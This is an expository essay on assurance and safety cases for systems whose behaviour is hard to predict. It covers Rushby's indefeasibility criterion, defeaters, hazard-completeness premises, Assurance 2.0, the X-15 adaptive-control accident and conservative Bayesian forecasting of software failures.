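# Assurance cases for systems that are not fully predictable

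## Assurance cases and why they depend on prediction

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated critical property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. Guidance on writing such cases exists for nuclear plants, railways, medical devices, cars, aircraft, oil and gas installations and defence equipment. Most readers are regulators deciding whether to approve the system, customers deciding whether to accept it, or operators deciding whether a change is safe.

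*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, adopts a standard definition of an assurance case. Under this definition, a case contains one or more claims about properties, a body of evidence, arguments that link the evidence and any assumptions to the claims, and a justification for the choice of main claim and method of reasoning. A case should also state the limits within which it is valid, including its authors' assumptions about how and where people will use the system.

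Before assurance cases, standards listed the evidence a developer had to produce, and civil aviation still works this way for software. Its guidelines, DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical programs, 33 of which need checking by people independent of the developers. The guidelines seem to be effective, but the computer scientist John Rushby (2017) points out in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that committees chose the objectives and nobody has a good account of why they work. An assurance case has to explain why its evidence is enough to support its claim. This explanation is most needed for a new kind of system, because the committees chose the objectives with older ones in mind.

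Rushby gives a deliberately trivial example, which looks like this when written out:

- Top claim: the software is correct.
  - Subclaim: the developers tested the software adequately.
    - Evidence: the test results.
    - Evidence: a description of how the developers chose the tests, and how much of the software the tests covered.
  - Evidence: version records confirming that the software in service is the software the developers tested.

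The top claim is the statement that the whole case is meant to justify. Each join in the tree is an argument step, with a written explanation of why the items below it suffice for the item above. Without the version records, everything else on the list may be true of the wrong program. A reason like this, why a step might be wrong or might not support its conclusion, is called a defeater. Real cases are huge, because testing alone can need dozens of supporting items, and each case has to deal with a great many defeaters.

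Even this toy case contains a forecast. The top claim covers every future use of the software, but the test results come from past runs, which are only a sample of the possible ones. Whoever makes the case must therefore believe that the software will keep behaving as it did, in circumstances that resemble those of the tests.

### Four claims, two about the world and two about the system

Rushby divides what an assurance case must establish into four claims, stated using the following terms. The world is everything outside the system that affects it or is affected by it, including people. Assumptions are statements about the world on which the case relies. Requirements describe only the change the system should bring about in the world, while the specification describes how the system is to achieve that change. The implementation is what the engineers build.

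Take a railway level crossing with an automatic barrier. The requirement is that no car is on the track when a train passes. The engineers assume that trains on this line travel at no more than 120 km/h and that drivers stop at a lowered barrier. The specification tells the controller to lower the barrier within ten seconds of a signal from a sensor one kilometre up the line. The implementation is the controller with its program and motor. The four claims are then:

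1. What the requirements ask for is what the customer really wants.
2. The assumptions are true of the world.
3. Any system that meets the specification will also meet the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The system as built does what the specification lays down, given the assumptions.

Claims 1 and 2 are about the world, including what people want and what trains and drivers do. Engineers call the work of supporting these claims validation, and the evidence is mostly about process, such as how the developers got the requirements from the customer and how they checked their assumptions for mistakes. Claims 3 and 4 are about the system, and supporting them is called verification. Engineers do this by comparing one document with another, and if the implementation is software, they can do part of the comparison by mathematical proof.

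No proof of that kind establishes claim 2, and both verification claims end with the words "given the assumptions". At 120 km/h, a train takes thirty seconds to cover the kilometre from the sensor, which leaves cars twenty seconds to clear the track after the barrier is down. If the railway introduces a train that runs at 240 km/h, cars have only five seconds. The crossing is then dangerous, even though the program still matches its specification and any proof of that is still valid.

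If any of the four claims is false, the system has a fault, which is a defect that may go unnoticed for years. A failure occurs when circumstances trigger the fault and the system departs from its required behaviour. For critical requirements, which concern avoiding harm, Rushby thinks a common source of trouble is unanticipated behaviour in a component or a neighbouring system. Engineers therefore search in advance for hazards, or circumstances that could lead the system to cause harm, and the case must give grounds for believing that the search was thorough.

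### The two underlying assumptions

Assurance cases rest on what Rushby calls two bedrock assumptions. The first is that engineers can predict the system's future behaviour in the world. The second is that with enough effort they can obtain near-omniscient insight into that behaviour, so that their justification is indefeasible, meaning that no imaginable new information would overturn it. The first can hold without the second, because a program may follow fixed rules that determine what it does on any given input and still have so many possible runs that no team finds the dangerous ones.

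Engineers who work from existing aviation standards have reached a similar conclusion. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines whether software that changes its behaviour in service could meet the requirements for safety assurance. It traces those requirements to the idea that people can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins, and it treats any departure from that idea as a problem that needs its own evaluation.

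Rushby considers the two assumptions credible only where both the system and its world are fully predictable. Conventional aircraft systems come close. He remarks that nothing is modelled more accurately than the flow of air over a wing. Flaps and landing gear are simple devices that fail in well-understood ways, and the people involved are trained, disciplined pilots and controllers.

Aircraft systems are predictable by design. The FAA requires them to be deterministic, so that the same inputs in the same state always give the same result. This requirement limits how the software schedules its tasks and restricts the use of multiple processor cores and of caches, the small fast memories that make a program's timing depend on what the processor was doing just before.

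The rule also governs how the aircraft flies. A control law determines how a flight computer turns commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces, such as the ailerons on the wings. An airliner takes off slowly in warm, dense air and cruises near the speed of sound in cold, thin air, and no single fixed setting suits both. One adaptive control law, which adjusts itself in flight, could cover the whole range. Because regulators regard adaptive laws as insufficiently predictable, manufacturers use as many as 30 control laws, each certified separately, with complex rules to smooth the transitions between them.

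"Separate laws" slightly overstates the difference between them. Rushby's 2011 slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, describe them as usually one controller with up to 30 sets of gains, the numbers that fix how strongly it reacts to an error. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains why this arrangement, known as gain scheduling, is so much easier to approve. At any one flight condition the aircraft has an ordinary fixed controller, which engineers can check by simulation and flight test at the condition for which they chose its gains. With a fine enough grid of conditions, they can handle virtually any set, provided they can define it beforehand.

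Engineers normally show that a controller is stable by analysing it against a model of the aircraft, but an adaptive controller learns part of that model in flight, so they have no fixed object to check. Rushby adds that the controller and its learning mechanism share one task and can interfere with each other. He thought advanced control theory could overcome both difficulties. A further difficulty is that certification guidelines expect software to be a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, which an adaptive controller's software is not. When Jacklin wrote in 2008, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace.

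The second assumption is also hard to meet. Adaptive control is attractive partly because it might save a damaged aircraft, but an assurance case for that use would have to state what damage it covers. Rushby found this almost impossible to do usefully, because any part of any flight surface might break, and it matters whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping. He concluded that the case may as well assume an undamaged aircraft, which leaves only weak assurance for the adaptive controller in the situation it was installed to handle.

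### The X-15 accident

Regulators also have historical reasons for caution. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive control system called the MH-96. The system kept raising its gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a preset size. This made the aircraft respond as sharply as it safely could at every speed and altitude.

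For most of the programme this worked well. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and reports high reliability and a nearly constant response across essentially all aerodynamic flight conditions. The designers had not needed accurate prior knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The paper also lists two drawbacks. Stray inputs could lower the gain at bad moments, and the gain sometimes rose past the critical point, after which the aircraft's motions grew instead of dying away.

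On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on a high-altitude flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs it almost second by second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and a little under four minutes after launch he radioed that he was in a spin. He came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive flight control system went into a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft began to break up seventeen seconds after that, and Adams died. A 2014 NASA review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy,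 Orr and colleagues), calls it the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to loads from the oscillation that the adaptive system induced, but they also assign responsibility well beyond the adaptive system. Management had not required environmental tests of the probe, because nobody classed it as critical to flight. Ground controllers kept telling Adams that he looked "real good" after their own data had turned erratic, and an early abort would very likely have saved him. He seems to have forgotten to switch the adaptive system off when he took manual control.

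Rushby concludes that the trouble lay in how adaptive control behaved in the presence of other failures, not in adaptive control alone. He adds that one elevon, a surface that controls both pitch and roll, had lost 80% of its effectiveness. That figure is a modeling assumption, not a measurement from the aircraft. For the accident, Rushby cites Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*. An earlier conference paper by the same three engineers, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, included the 80% loss in a simulation to represent the electrical disturbance.

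Dydek and colleagues also gave the simulated aircraft a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical guarantee of stability, and it recovered from the same fault. This is reasonable evidence against the view that adaptive control is inherently unsafe. But the new controller's equations contain a term for lost control effectiveness, so its designers had already foreseen the kind of failure they tested. In 1967 no one had foreseen that a minor experiment in a wingtip would upset the control system's electrical supply, although the system's tendency to oscillate at high gain was already known. The second of the four claims was false because the control system's environment included an arcing motor that nobody had written down.

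### The question and its two dimensions

Conventional aviation excludes whatever engineers cannot predict, but this is no longer possible for many newer systems. A self-driving car interprets the road using machine learning, whose internal workings are opaque, and it shares that road with people whose behaviour nobody can model well. Rushby therefore asks what else credible assurance could be based on, and he identifies two dimensions to the question.

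A property is a statement about a system's behaviour that each possible run either satisfies or violates. One property is stronger than another if it implies the other but the other does not imply it. For example, "the car stays in its lane" is stronger than "the car stays on the road". Rushby writes that a strong property "may not be indefeasibly predictable, but a weaker one might". *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, a set of his slides from the same period, adds that engineers may need to know less about a system to justify a weaker claim about it.

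The other dimension is the location of the unpredictability. It may lie in the system, where the architecture can sometimes contain it, or in the world, or in both. Rushby draws no grid, but his examples fill one:

| | Predictable world | Unpredictable world |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable system** | Conventional aircraft controls in normal flight | The autopilot of Air France flight 447 after ice blocked the airspeed probes |
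| **Unpredictable system** | An adaptive control law in normal flight | A self-driving car with learned vision, in traffic |

The Air France entry is the least obvious. In 2009, ice crystals cut off the airliner's airspeed data over the Atlantic. The autopilot detected the problem and handed control to the pilots, as its designers intended. The pilot flying misread the situation and kept the aircraft stalled until it hit the sea, killing everyone on board. The example belongs in the top row only if the system is the autopilot, and the probes and pilots are part of its environment. Someone who counts the crew as part of the system would move it down a row. The X-15 raises the same difficulty, since the faulty probe was inside the aircraft but outside the control system. Engineers therefore have to decide where the system ends before they can say where the unpredictability lies. The SCSC Assurance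 Case Working Group includes the system's boundary among the things a case must communicate.

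## What it takes for a case to count as a guarantee

Nobody knows everything about a system and its environment, so an assurance case cannot make its top claim certain. It can at best justify belief in the claim, so its developers need a standard for when the justification is good enough. Rushby takes his standard, indefeasibility, from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

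### Where indefeasibility comes from

For most of the time since Plato, philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. Bertrand Russell described a counterexample, which OpenStax's *Knowledge* dates to 1948. In Rushby's retelling, Alice sees a clock that reads two and concludes that it is two o'clock. Her belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Rushby says that if this were an assurance case, reviewers would fault Alice for ignoring the hazard of a faulty clock.

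The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells one of two further cases that Edmund Gettier published in 1963. A man has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and he deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The man's logic is valid, but he does not know his conclusion, because he reached it from a false premise and it is true only by accident. Using strict logic in an assurance case likewise gives no protection against a false premise.

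Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson replied in 1969 that knowledge requires a justification that nothing defeats. Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*, sets out their successive definitions. On the first, a true statement defeats a justification if adding it to the evidence would leave the belief no longer completely justified. "The clock has stopped" defeats Alice's justification in this way. But the definition is too broad. Suppose a professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Unknown to the professor, Tom's mother, a pathological liar, has said that the thief was Tom's twin brother. It is true that she said this, and the professor would waver if he heard it, but a lie he never heard should not deprive him of knowledge. Lehrer and Paxson therefore narrowed the definition so that a truth defeats a justification only if the believer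 was justified in thinking it false. The professor had no view about Mrs Grabit, so the fact that she said this does not defeat his justification.

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, relaxes the philosophers' requirement that no new information would change the verdict. He requires only that no new information anyone can imagine would change it. Philosophers need to separate knowledge from lucky truth, but engineers have no use for lucky truths in the first place.

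Rushby's test is looser than the philosophers' theories, in which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a fact can defeat a justification whether or not anybody has thought of it. Under those theories, the arcing motor in the X-15's wingtip would have defeated any safety case written for the flight. The same case might have passed Rushby's test, since nobody had foreseen the problem. Engineers can only apply Rushby's version, so whether a case passes depends partly on how hard people have tried to imagine what could go wrong.

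### Weighing the evidence

A case can fail because its evidence is too weak or because it leaves something out, and Rushby treats these faults differently. He first rearranges the argument so that each step rests either on evidence or on subclaims, never on both. People then weigh the steps that rest on evidence and use logic to check those that rest on subclaims.

The obvious way to weigh evidence is to ask how probable the claim is once the evidence is in. But a high answer may only mean that the assessor believed the claim all along. Rushby prefers to ask how well the evidence E separates the claim C from its opposite, and one measure he recommends, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

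(P(E given C) − P(E given not-C)) / (P(E given C) + P(E given not-C))

The result is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a correct program has a 99% chance of passing a set of tests, and a faulty one has a 50% chance. A pass then scores 0.33. If a faulty program has only a 5% chance of passing, a pass scores 0.90. In a worked example by Rushby, extra evidence that the specification was suitable for testing hardly changed the probability that the program was correct, but raised this measure from 0.49 to 0.76.

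Once the weight of evidence for a claim passes a threshold, the team treats the claim as a settled fact. Rushby concedes that credible probabilities are hard to obtain and that skilled people will usually judge the evidence without calculating them. He hopes that trial calculations will sharpen their judgment and help standards writers set thresholds.

An assurance case can be finished even though testing never covers every possible run. Rushby calls this kind of shortfall graduated, because a team can reduce it by testing more. If the team tested the wrong version of the program, however, further tests of that version would be worthless too. Rushby calls this a noetic defeater, and a finished case must rule out all defeaters of this kind.

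### Closing the gaps in the reasoning

A reasoning step is deductive if its claim must be true whenever all its subclaims are true, and inductive if the subclaims only suggest the claim. Most writers on assurance cases accept inductive steps. Rushby accepts them while a team is still building its case, but wants every step in the finished case to be deductive.

The level crossing shows the difference. A first attempt at the argument might read:

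- Every train triggers the sensor at least thirty seconds before it reaches the crossing.
- The barrier is down within ten seconds of the signal.
- These suggest that no car is on the track when a train passes.

The missing premise is that any car on the track when the barrier comes down leaves within twenty seconds, and that no other car enters before the train has passed. With this premise added, the conclusion follows strictly. Rushby writes the repair in general form, where the p's are the original subclaims, c is the claim and a is whatever was missing:

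- Before: p1 AND p2 SUGGESTS c
- After: a AND p1 AND p2 IMPLIES c

He argues that adding a premise can repair every inductive step worth having, because a step that no premise could repair would be a fallacy. The premise "if p1 and p2 are true, then so is c" always works but adds no information. The repair is useful only when the new premise is specific enough to check. The premise about cars is specific enough, and most people who read it will soon think of a car that stalls on the track. The railway then has to deal with stalled cars, perhaps by installing an obstacle detector.

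Rushby's other reason for insisting on deduction is that real cases are large. Nobody can keep all of a large case in mind, so reviewers have to check it one step at a time. For a deductive step, they only need to decide whether the subclaims imply the claim. In an inductive step, the subclaims don't fully establish the claim, and reviewers may have to search the rest of the case for something that fills the gap before they can tell whether it matters.

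Many steps in an assurance case split a claim into separate claims about the items on a list, and engineers can sometimes be sure that the list is complete. For example, design documents might show that a program has only three parts, which run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The program will then finish within 10 milliseconds, given a suitable assumption about the mechanism that links the parts. Even a complete list of parts is not always enough. Rushby points out that nobody can prove an aeroplane safe by proving that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Engineers can find all the parts in the design documents, but they have no such list of hazards.

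### "These are all the hazards"

In a typical safety argument, the team lists the hazards, shows that the design eliminates or adequately reduces each one, and concludes that the system is safe. Critics call the last step unavoidably inductive, because the team may have missed a hazard. Rushby adds the premise that the listed hazards are the only ones, which makes the step deductive.

He writes that the rearrangement "is not a trick", because the doubt now attaches to a single claim, which needs its own evidence about what method the team used to search for hazards, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked before. He grants that, strictly speaking, all assurance cases are inductive, since nobody is omniscient. His rearrangement puts all the uncertainty into the evidence, where people have tools for weighing it.

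Adding the premise does not in itself make it less likely that the team missed a hazard, but the authors must now defend the list as complete, and reviewers know what to attack. Rushby contrasts authors who allow that there may be further conditions with authors who declare that "this is where we make our stand". The premise also closes a loophole in Lehrer and Paxson's narrower definition, under which a hazard that the authors had no view about would not defeat their case, just as Mrs Grabit's story does not defeat the professor's belief. Authors who claim that their list is complete have taken the view that no other hazard exists, so any omission counts against them.

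By Rushby's own measure, a diligent search is weak evidence for this premise, because its records look much the same whether or not it missed something. If diligent teams produced 90% of all complete hazard lists and 60% of all incomplete ones, diligence would score only 0.2. These figures are invented. Real ones would have to come from experience of how often the same method had missed something in similar systems, and there is no such experience for a new kind of system. Better evidence would come from a second team that used a different method, without seeing the first list, and found nothing new, because that result would be surprising if the first list had gaps. However, two teams with the same training can miss the same hazards.

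Aviation's long record is good evidence that aircraft software meets its specifications, but weaker evidence that engineers have thought of everything that could go wrong. Rushby wrote in 2020 that no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software assured to the highest level. He did not count the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as exceptions because, as far as he knew, the flight-control software had met its requirements, and the requirements were wrong. He blames Boeing for failing to apply the relevant guidelines with any diligence, and a diligent search might well have found the problem. But regulators had certified the aircraft, so their review did not catch the lack of diligence.

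A more general objection comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature only if nothing rigid encases part of it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. If even a simple physical law depends on an endless list of unstated conditions, no team can list every condition its case depends on. Other philosophers reject Hempel's argument. Rushby regards it as the hazard problem again and gives the same answer, that the team should state the conditions and provide evidence that they are sufficient.

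He also acknowledges that the method works only if "the space of possibilities is knowable and enumerable", and he thinks self-driving cars on a busy freeway call this into question. On the freeway, engineers have the least evidence for the premise that completes the deduction.

### Critics and a rival method

Rushby identifies confirmation bias as the main objection to assurance cases, citing a 2011 article by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek information that supports a hypothesis and neglect information that might refute it, and people whose job is to argue that a system is safe are at risk of it. Rushby's remedy is to have several reviewers with different points of view look for defeaters in the case, and to keep a record of their challenges and the replies. Reviewers could raise trivial objections forever, but he expects a thorough case to shorten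 these disputes because it will already contain answers to most of them. Such review should work well for finding weak steps in the written argument, but it is less reliable for finding missing hazards, because reviewers who start from the developers' argument also start from the developers' picture of the system.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed a method in which engineers start with doubts about a system and try to refute the claim that it is unsafe, instead of arguing that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, trace the method to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 suggested establishing a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. The engineers' confidence is "Baconian", meaning it depends on how many of the identified doubts they have eliminated, so nine out of ten is better than five out of ten. Engineers have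 used such arguments on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from damage.

Eliminative argument is a direct answer to Leveson, since its whole method is to look for faults. The count of eliminated doubts is less convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that a team can inflate it by adding doubts that differ only trivially, and that nobody judges a hazard analysis by the number of hazards it finds. The count also covers only the doubts that somebody raised. A team that has eliminated all ten of its doubts may have missed an eleventh, so it needs a completeness premise just as much as Rushby does.

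Other researchers have tried to calculate a probability for the top claim from the probabilities of everything below it. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such schemes in 2017. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which combine probabilities that depend on one another. Five used Dempster–Shafer theory or similar methods, which represent ignorance separately from disbelief, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples that the schemes' inventors had published and found that all 12 schemes could give implausible results.

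Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these schemes fail because they use a single number for two jobs, measuring confidence in an argument and checking whether the argument holds together at all. They check the logic first and calculate a probability only for cases that pass. (Turning confidence in a design into a forecast of failures is a separate problem.)

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in safety cases, and Rushby later developed Assurance 2.0, a framework that allows only five kinds of argument step. Each step generally comes with a side-claim, an extra premise meant to make the step deductive. When a step divides a claim among hazards, the side-claim is that the team has identified all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. Rushby once added this premise as a repair, and it is now a standard part of the design.

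Assurance 2.0 also separates what the evidence measures from the useful conclusion people draw from it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage were missing from these figures because they were not coming back, and he advised putting the armour where there were fewer holes. If the analysts had written "the fuselage has the most damage" and "armour on the fuselage will save the most planes" as separate claims, they would have had to justify the move from one to the other.

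To counter confirmation bias, the framework records doubts, called defeaters, in the case itself. Anyone with a doubt attaches it to the suspect part of the argument, and the accompanying software treats the affected claim as unsupported until somebody resolves the doubt. The team investigates and builds a small argument for or against the doubt. If the doubt is justified, they change the case and perhaps the system. Otherwise, they can keep the doubt and its refutation on file for later reviewers who have the same worry.

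A team may also accept a doubt as residual. For example, engineers may design a system to withstand the failure of one sensor because experience indicates that this is enough, although two could always fail. Bloomfield and Rushby classify the risk from such doubts as follows:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold for concern, so the team must eliminate or reduce it |
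| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose total is below the threshold |
| Negligible | Many similar doubts that stay below the threshold even when taken together |

Minor doubts arise, for instance, when an automatic program checker leaves some questions for people to decide. Ten such doubts "might be OK, but not 100", according to the paper.

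One of Bloomfield and Rushby's own methods for quantifying confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the supporting claims. Ten independent claims at 99% each give about 90% for the top claim, but deleting five of them raises the result to 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this oddity in 2024 and argued that deleting a necessary claim breaks the deduction, so the team has to repair the argument and reassess its confidence. In August 2025 they added a note saying that they no longer recommended this method or a related one for general use, and that they preferred more precise methods they had since developed. Graydon and Holloway's caution seems to have been justified.

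Allowing residual doubts may be an admission that indefeasibility is too strict a standard. In 2017, Rushby wanted every defeater defeated and every finished step to be deductive. By 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby were asking for deductive steps "whenever possible". In 2024, they explained that indefeasibility "does not mean that we must eliminate all doubts". The team must have identified the doubts and be confident that they will not change the decision.

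This weakens the top claim. Everyone involved knows that two sensors can fail and that the system might then be unsafe, so the team can no longer defend "the system is safe" against all imaginable information. It can still defend the decision to put the system into service at that level of risk, which is sensible and close to what a regulator has to decide. But somebody must estimate how likely each remaining doubt is to prove correct and how much harm could follow, so the case rests on more than strict deduction from settled facts.

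The change makes no difference for unknown hazards, because a team can record only the doubts that someone has had. Everything else still depends on the side-claim about the hazard search. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. In their 2022 report, they warn that when a system uses machine learning, it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why it should have the properties claimed for it. As an alternative, they mention placing the machine-learning component in an architecture that requires little or no trust in it.

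## From confidence in a design to a forecast of failures

An assurance case gives grounds for believing a claim about a system, but regulators often limit how often the system may fail, and applying those limits requires turning belief in the design into a forecast of failures. Aviation rules, for example, require any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". The FAA takes this to mean that such a failure is not expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type, and it offers a probability of about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour as an aid to judgement.

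Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli explain that a program is either right or wrong on a given input, but inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so failures occur at random. The calculations in this section count trials, which may be hours, flights or miles, and assume that every trial has the same chance of failure, independent of the others.

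### Why testing alone is not enough

Suppose a system has passed n trials and nobody knows anything else about it. Its probability of failure per trial, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. A simple way to express this ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every value of q as equally likely before testing starts. A system with failure probability q survives n trials with probability (1−q)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of q gives:

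- Chance of surviving n trials: 1/(n+1)
- Chance of surviving 2n trials: 1/(2n+1)
- Chance of surviving n more trials after surviving n: (n+1)/(2n+1)

For a thousand trials the last figure is 1001/2001, so a successful thousand-hour test supports a probability of only just over one half that the next thousand hours will also be free of failures. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) for this rule. To be 99% sure of the next thousand hours, an assessor would need about 99,000 hours of testing without a failure.

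On this basis, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century. Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and ten copies would run for 114,000 years. Even then, one failure is too few for a good estimate.

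Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could find and fix bugs and then extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. If a system receives an input only once a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only 16 days. But a digital flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

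Testing can in principle support a modest claim, such as one failure in a thousand trials. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even this is demanding, because the testers must choose cases at random, in the proportions the system will meet in service, and recognise every failure. If any trial fails, the number of further trials they need rises steeply.

### The survival formula

Aircraft makers do not rely on testing alone. They examine the design and how it was built, and this gives them some confidence that it contains no relevant faults. Rushby shows how to use that confidence in a forecast. Let c be confidence in fault-freeness, meaning the subjective probability that the system has no fault relevant to the property claimed. Let q now be the probability of failure per trial if the system does have such a fault. There are two possibilities:

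- With probability c the system is fault-free, and it survives any number of trials.
- With probability 1−c the system is faulty, and it survives n trials with probability (1−q)ⁿ.

Adding them gives the chance of surviving n trials:

p(n) = c + (1−c)(1−q)ⁿ

Suppose the probability c that a system is fault-free is 0.9, and the probability q that a faulty system fails on any given trial is 0.001. The chance of surviving a thousand trials is then about 0.937. For ten thousand trials it is just above 0.9, and it never falls below 0.9 however long the system runs. If the system instead had a fixed failure rate above zero, a failure would eventually be almost certain. Confidence in fault-freeness is therefore useful for systems that will be in service far longer than anyone can test them.

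Rushby uses the formula to explain in retrospect why aircraft certification works. The chance of failure on a single trial is (1−c)q. The underlying rule is that nobody should anticipate a catastrophic failure in the life of the aircraft type. A c of 0.9 might satisfy this, if 90% is a fair reading of "not anticipated". If regulators instead assumed that every faulty system fails at once (q = 1), they would need c to be at least 1 − 10⁻⁹, which no engineer could honestly claim.

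Rushby also points out a weakness, since an authority that certifies ten aircraft types at 90% confidence should expect one of them to have faults, and the safety of that one depends on q. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% confident in a claim that the chance of a mishap per mission is 10⁻⁷, but thinks the chance could be 10⁻² if the claim is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand. That is ten thousand times the claimed chance, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong.

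### The worst case

To finish the forecast, the assessor seems to need a probability for every possible value of q. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply these probabilities (*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, 2013). People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software expert sees few critical systems and rarely learns their true failure rates.

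Strigini and Povyakalo therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can justify, and the mathematics finds the most pessimistic forecast consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Here the only stated belief is c. After r trials without failure, the chance of surviving m more is:

[c + (1−c)(1−q)^(r+m)] / [c + (1−c)(1−q)^r]

If q is large, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed during the tests, so a clean record is strong evidence that the system is fault-free. If q is tiny, even a faulty system will probably survive. The most dangerous value lies in between, where failures are rare enough to be missed by the tests but common enough to occur later. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading belief over many values of q never gives a worse forecast than concentrating it on one suitably chosen value, so the assessor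 only has to find the single worst value of q.

Suppose c is 0.9, the system has passed 1,000 trials, and its owners want it to reach 10,000 in total. The worst q is about one failure in 3,800 trials. A system with that fault has a 77% chance of passing the first 1,000 trials but only a 7% chance of passing all 10,000. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.071) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.768) ≈ 0.93

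The result is nearly the same for any large number of trials r and a total of 10r. Rushby describes the forecast in this range as well above the floor set by c, which seems generous because testing raises the forecast only from 0.90 to 0.93.

If c is zero, there is no worst-case guarantee. The formula reduces to (1−q)^m, which can be arbitrarily close to zero because the system may have been very lucky in its tests. The uniform prior gives about a 10% chance of reaching 10r, but only by assuming that all values of q are equally likely.

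Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate the c an assessor needs for a given forecast:

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | c needed for 90% confidence of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

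A record of past operation helps most with forecasts that cover about the same length of time. For a forecast a hundred times longer, the assessor must already have nearly all the hoped-for confidence before considering that record.

An assessor can easily make these calculations optimistic by accident. One way is to assume that, if the system is faulty, q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A faulty system would then fail half its trials on average and would almost certainly fail in the first few, so a short run of successes seems to prove that there is no fault. Strigini and Povyakalo found that the resulting forecasts were far from conservative, even though the assumption looks pessimistic.

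### What could justify the starting confidence

The forecast now depends on c, and Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support it. A company might show that it has used the same process to build a series of similar products that all proved fault-free. Or it might estimate how many faults there were to begin with, and use the share of faults its checks have caught in the past to calculate the chance that none remain.

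Both arguments face the difficulty that nobody can be certain a past product was fault-free. It may only have run for a long time without trouble. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace "no faults" with "a failure probability very close to zero", which long service can support, and outline a worst-case calculation for that too. They also admit that evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available. Companies that keep good internal records are best placed to use their approach.

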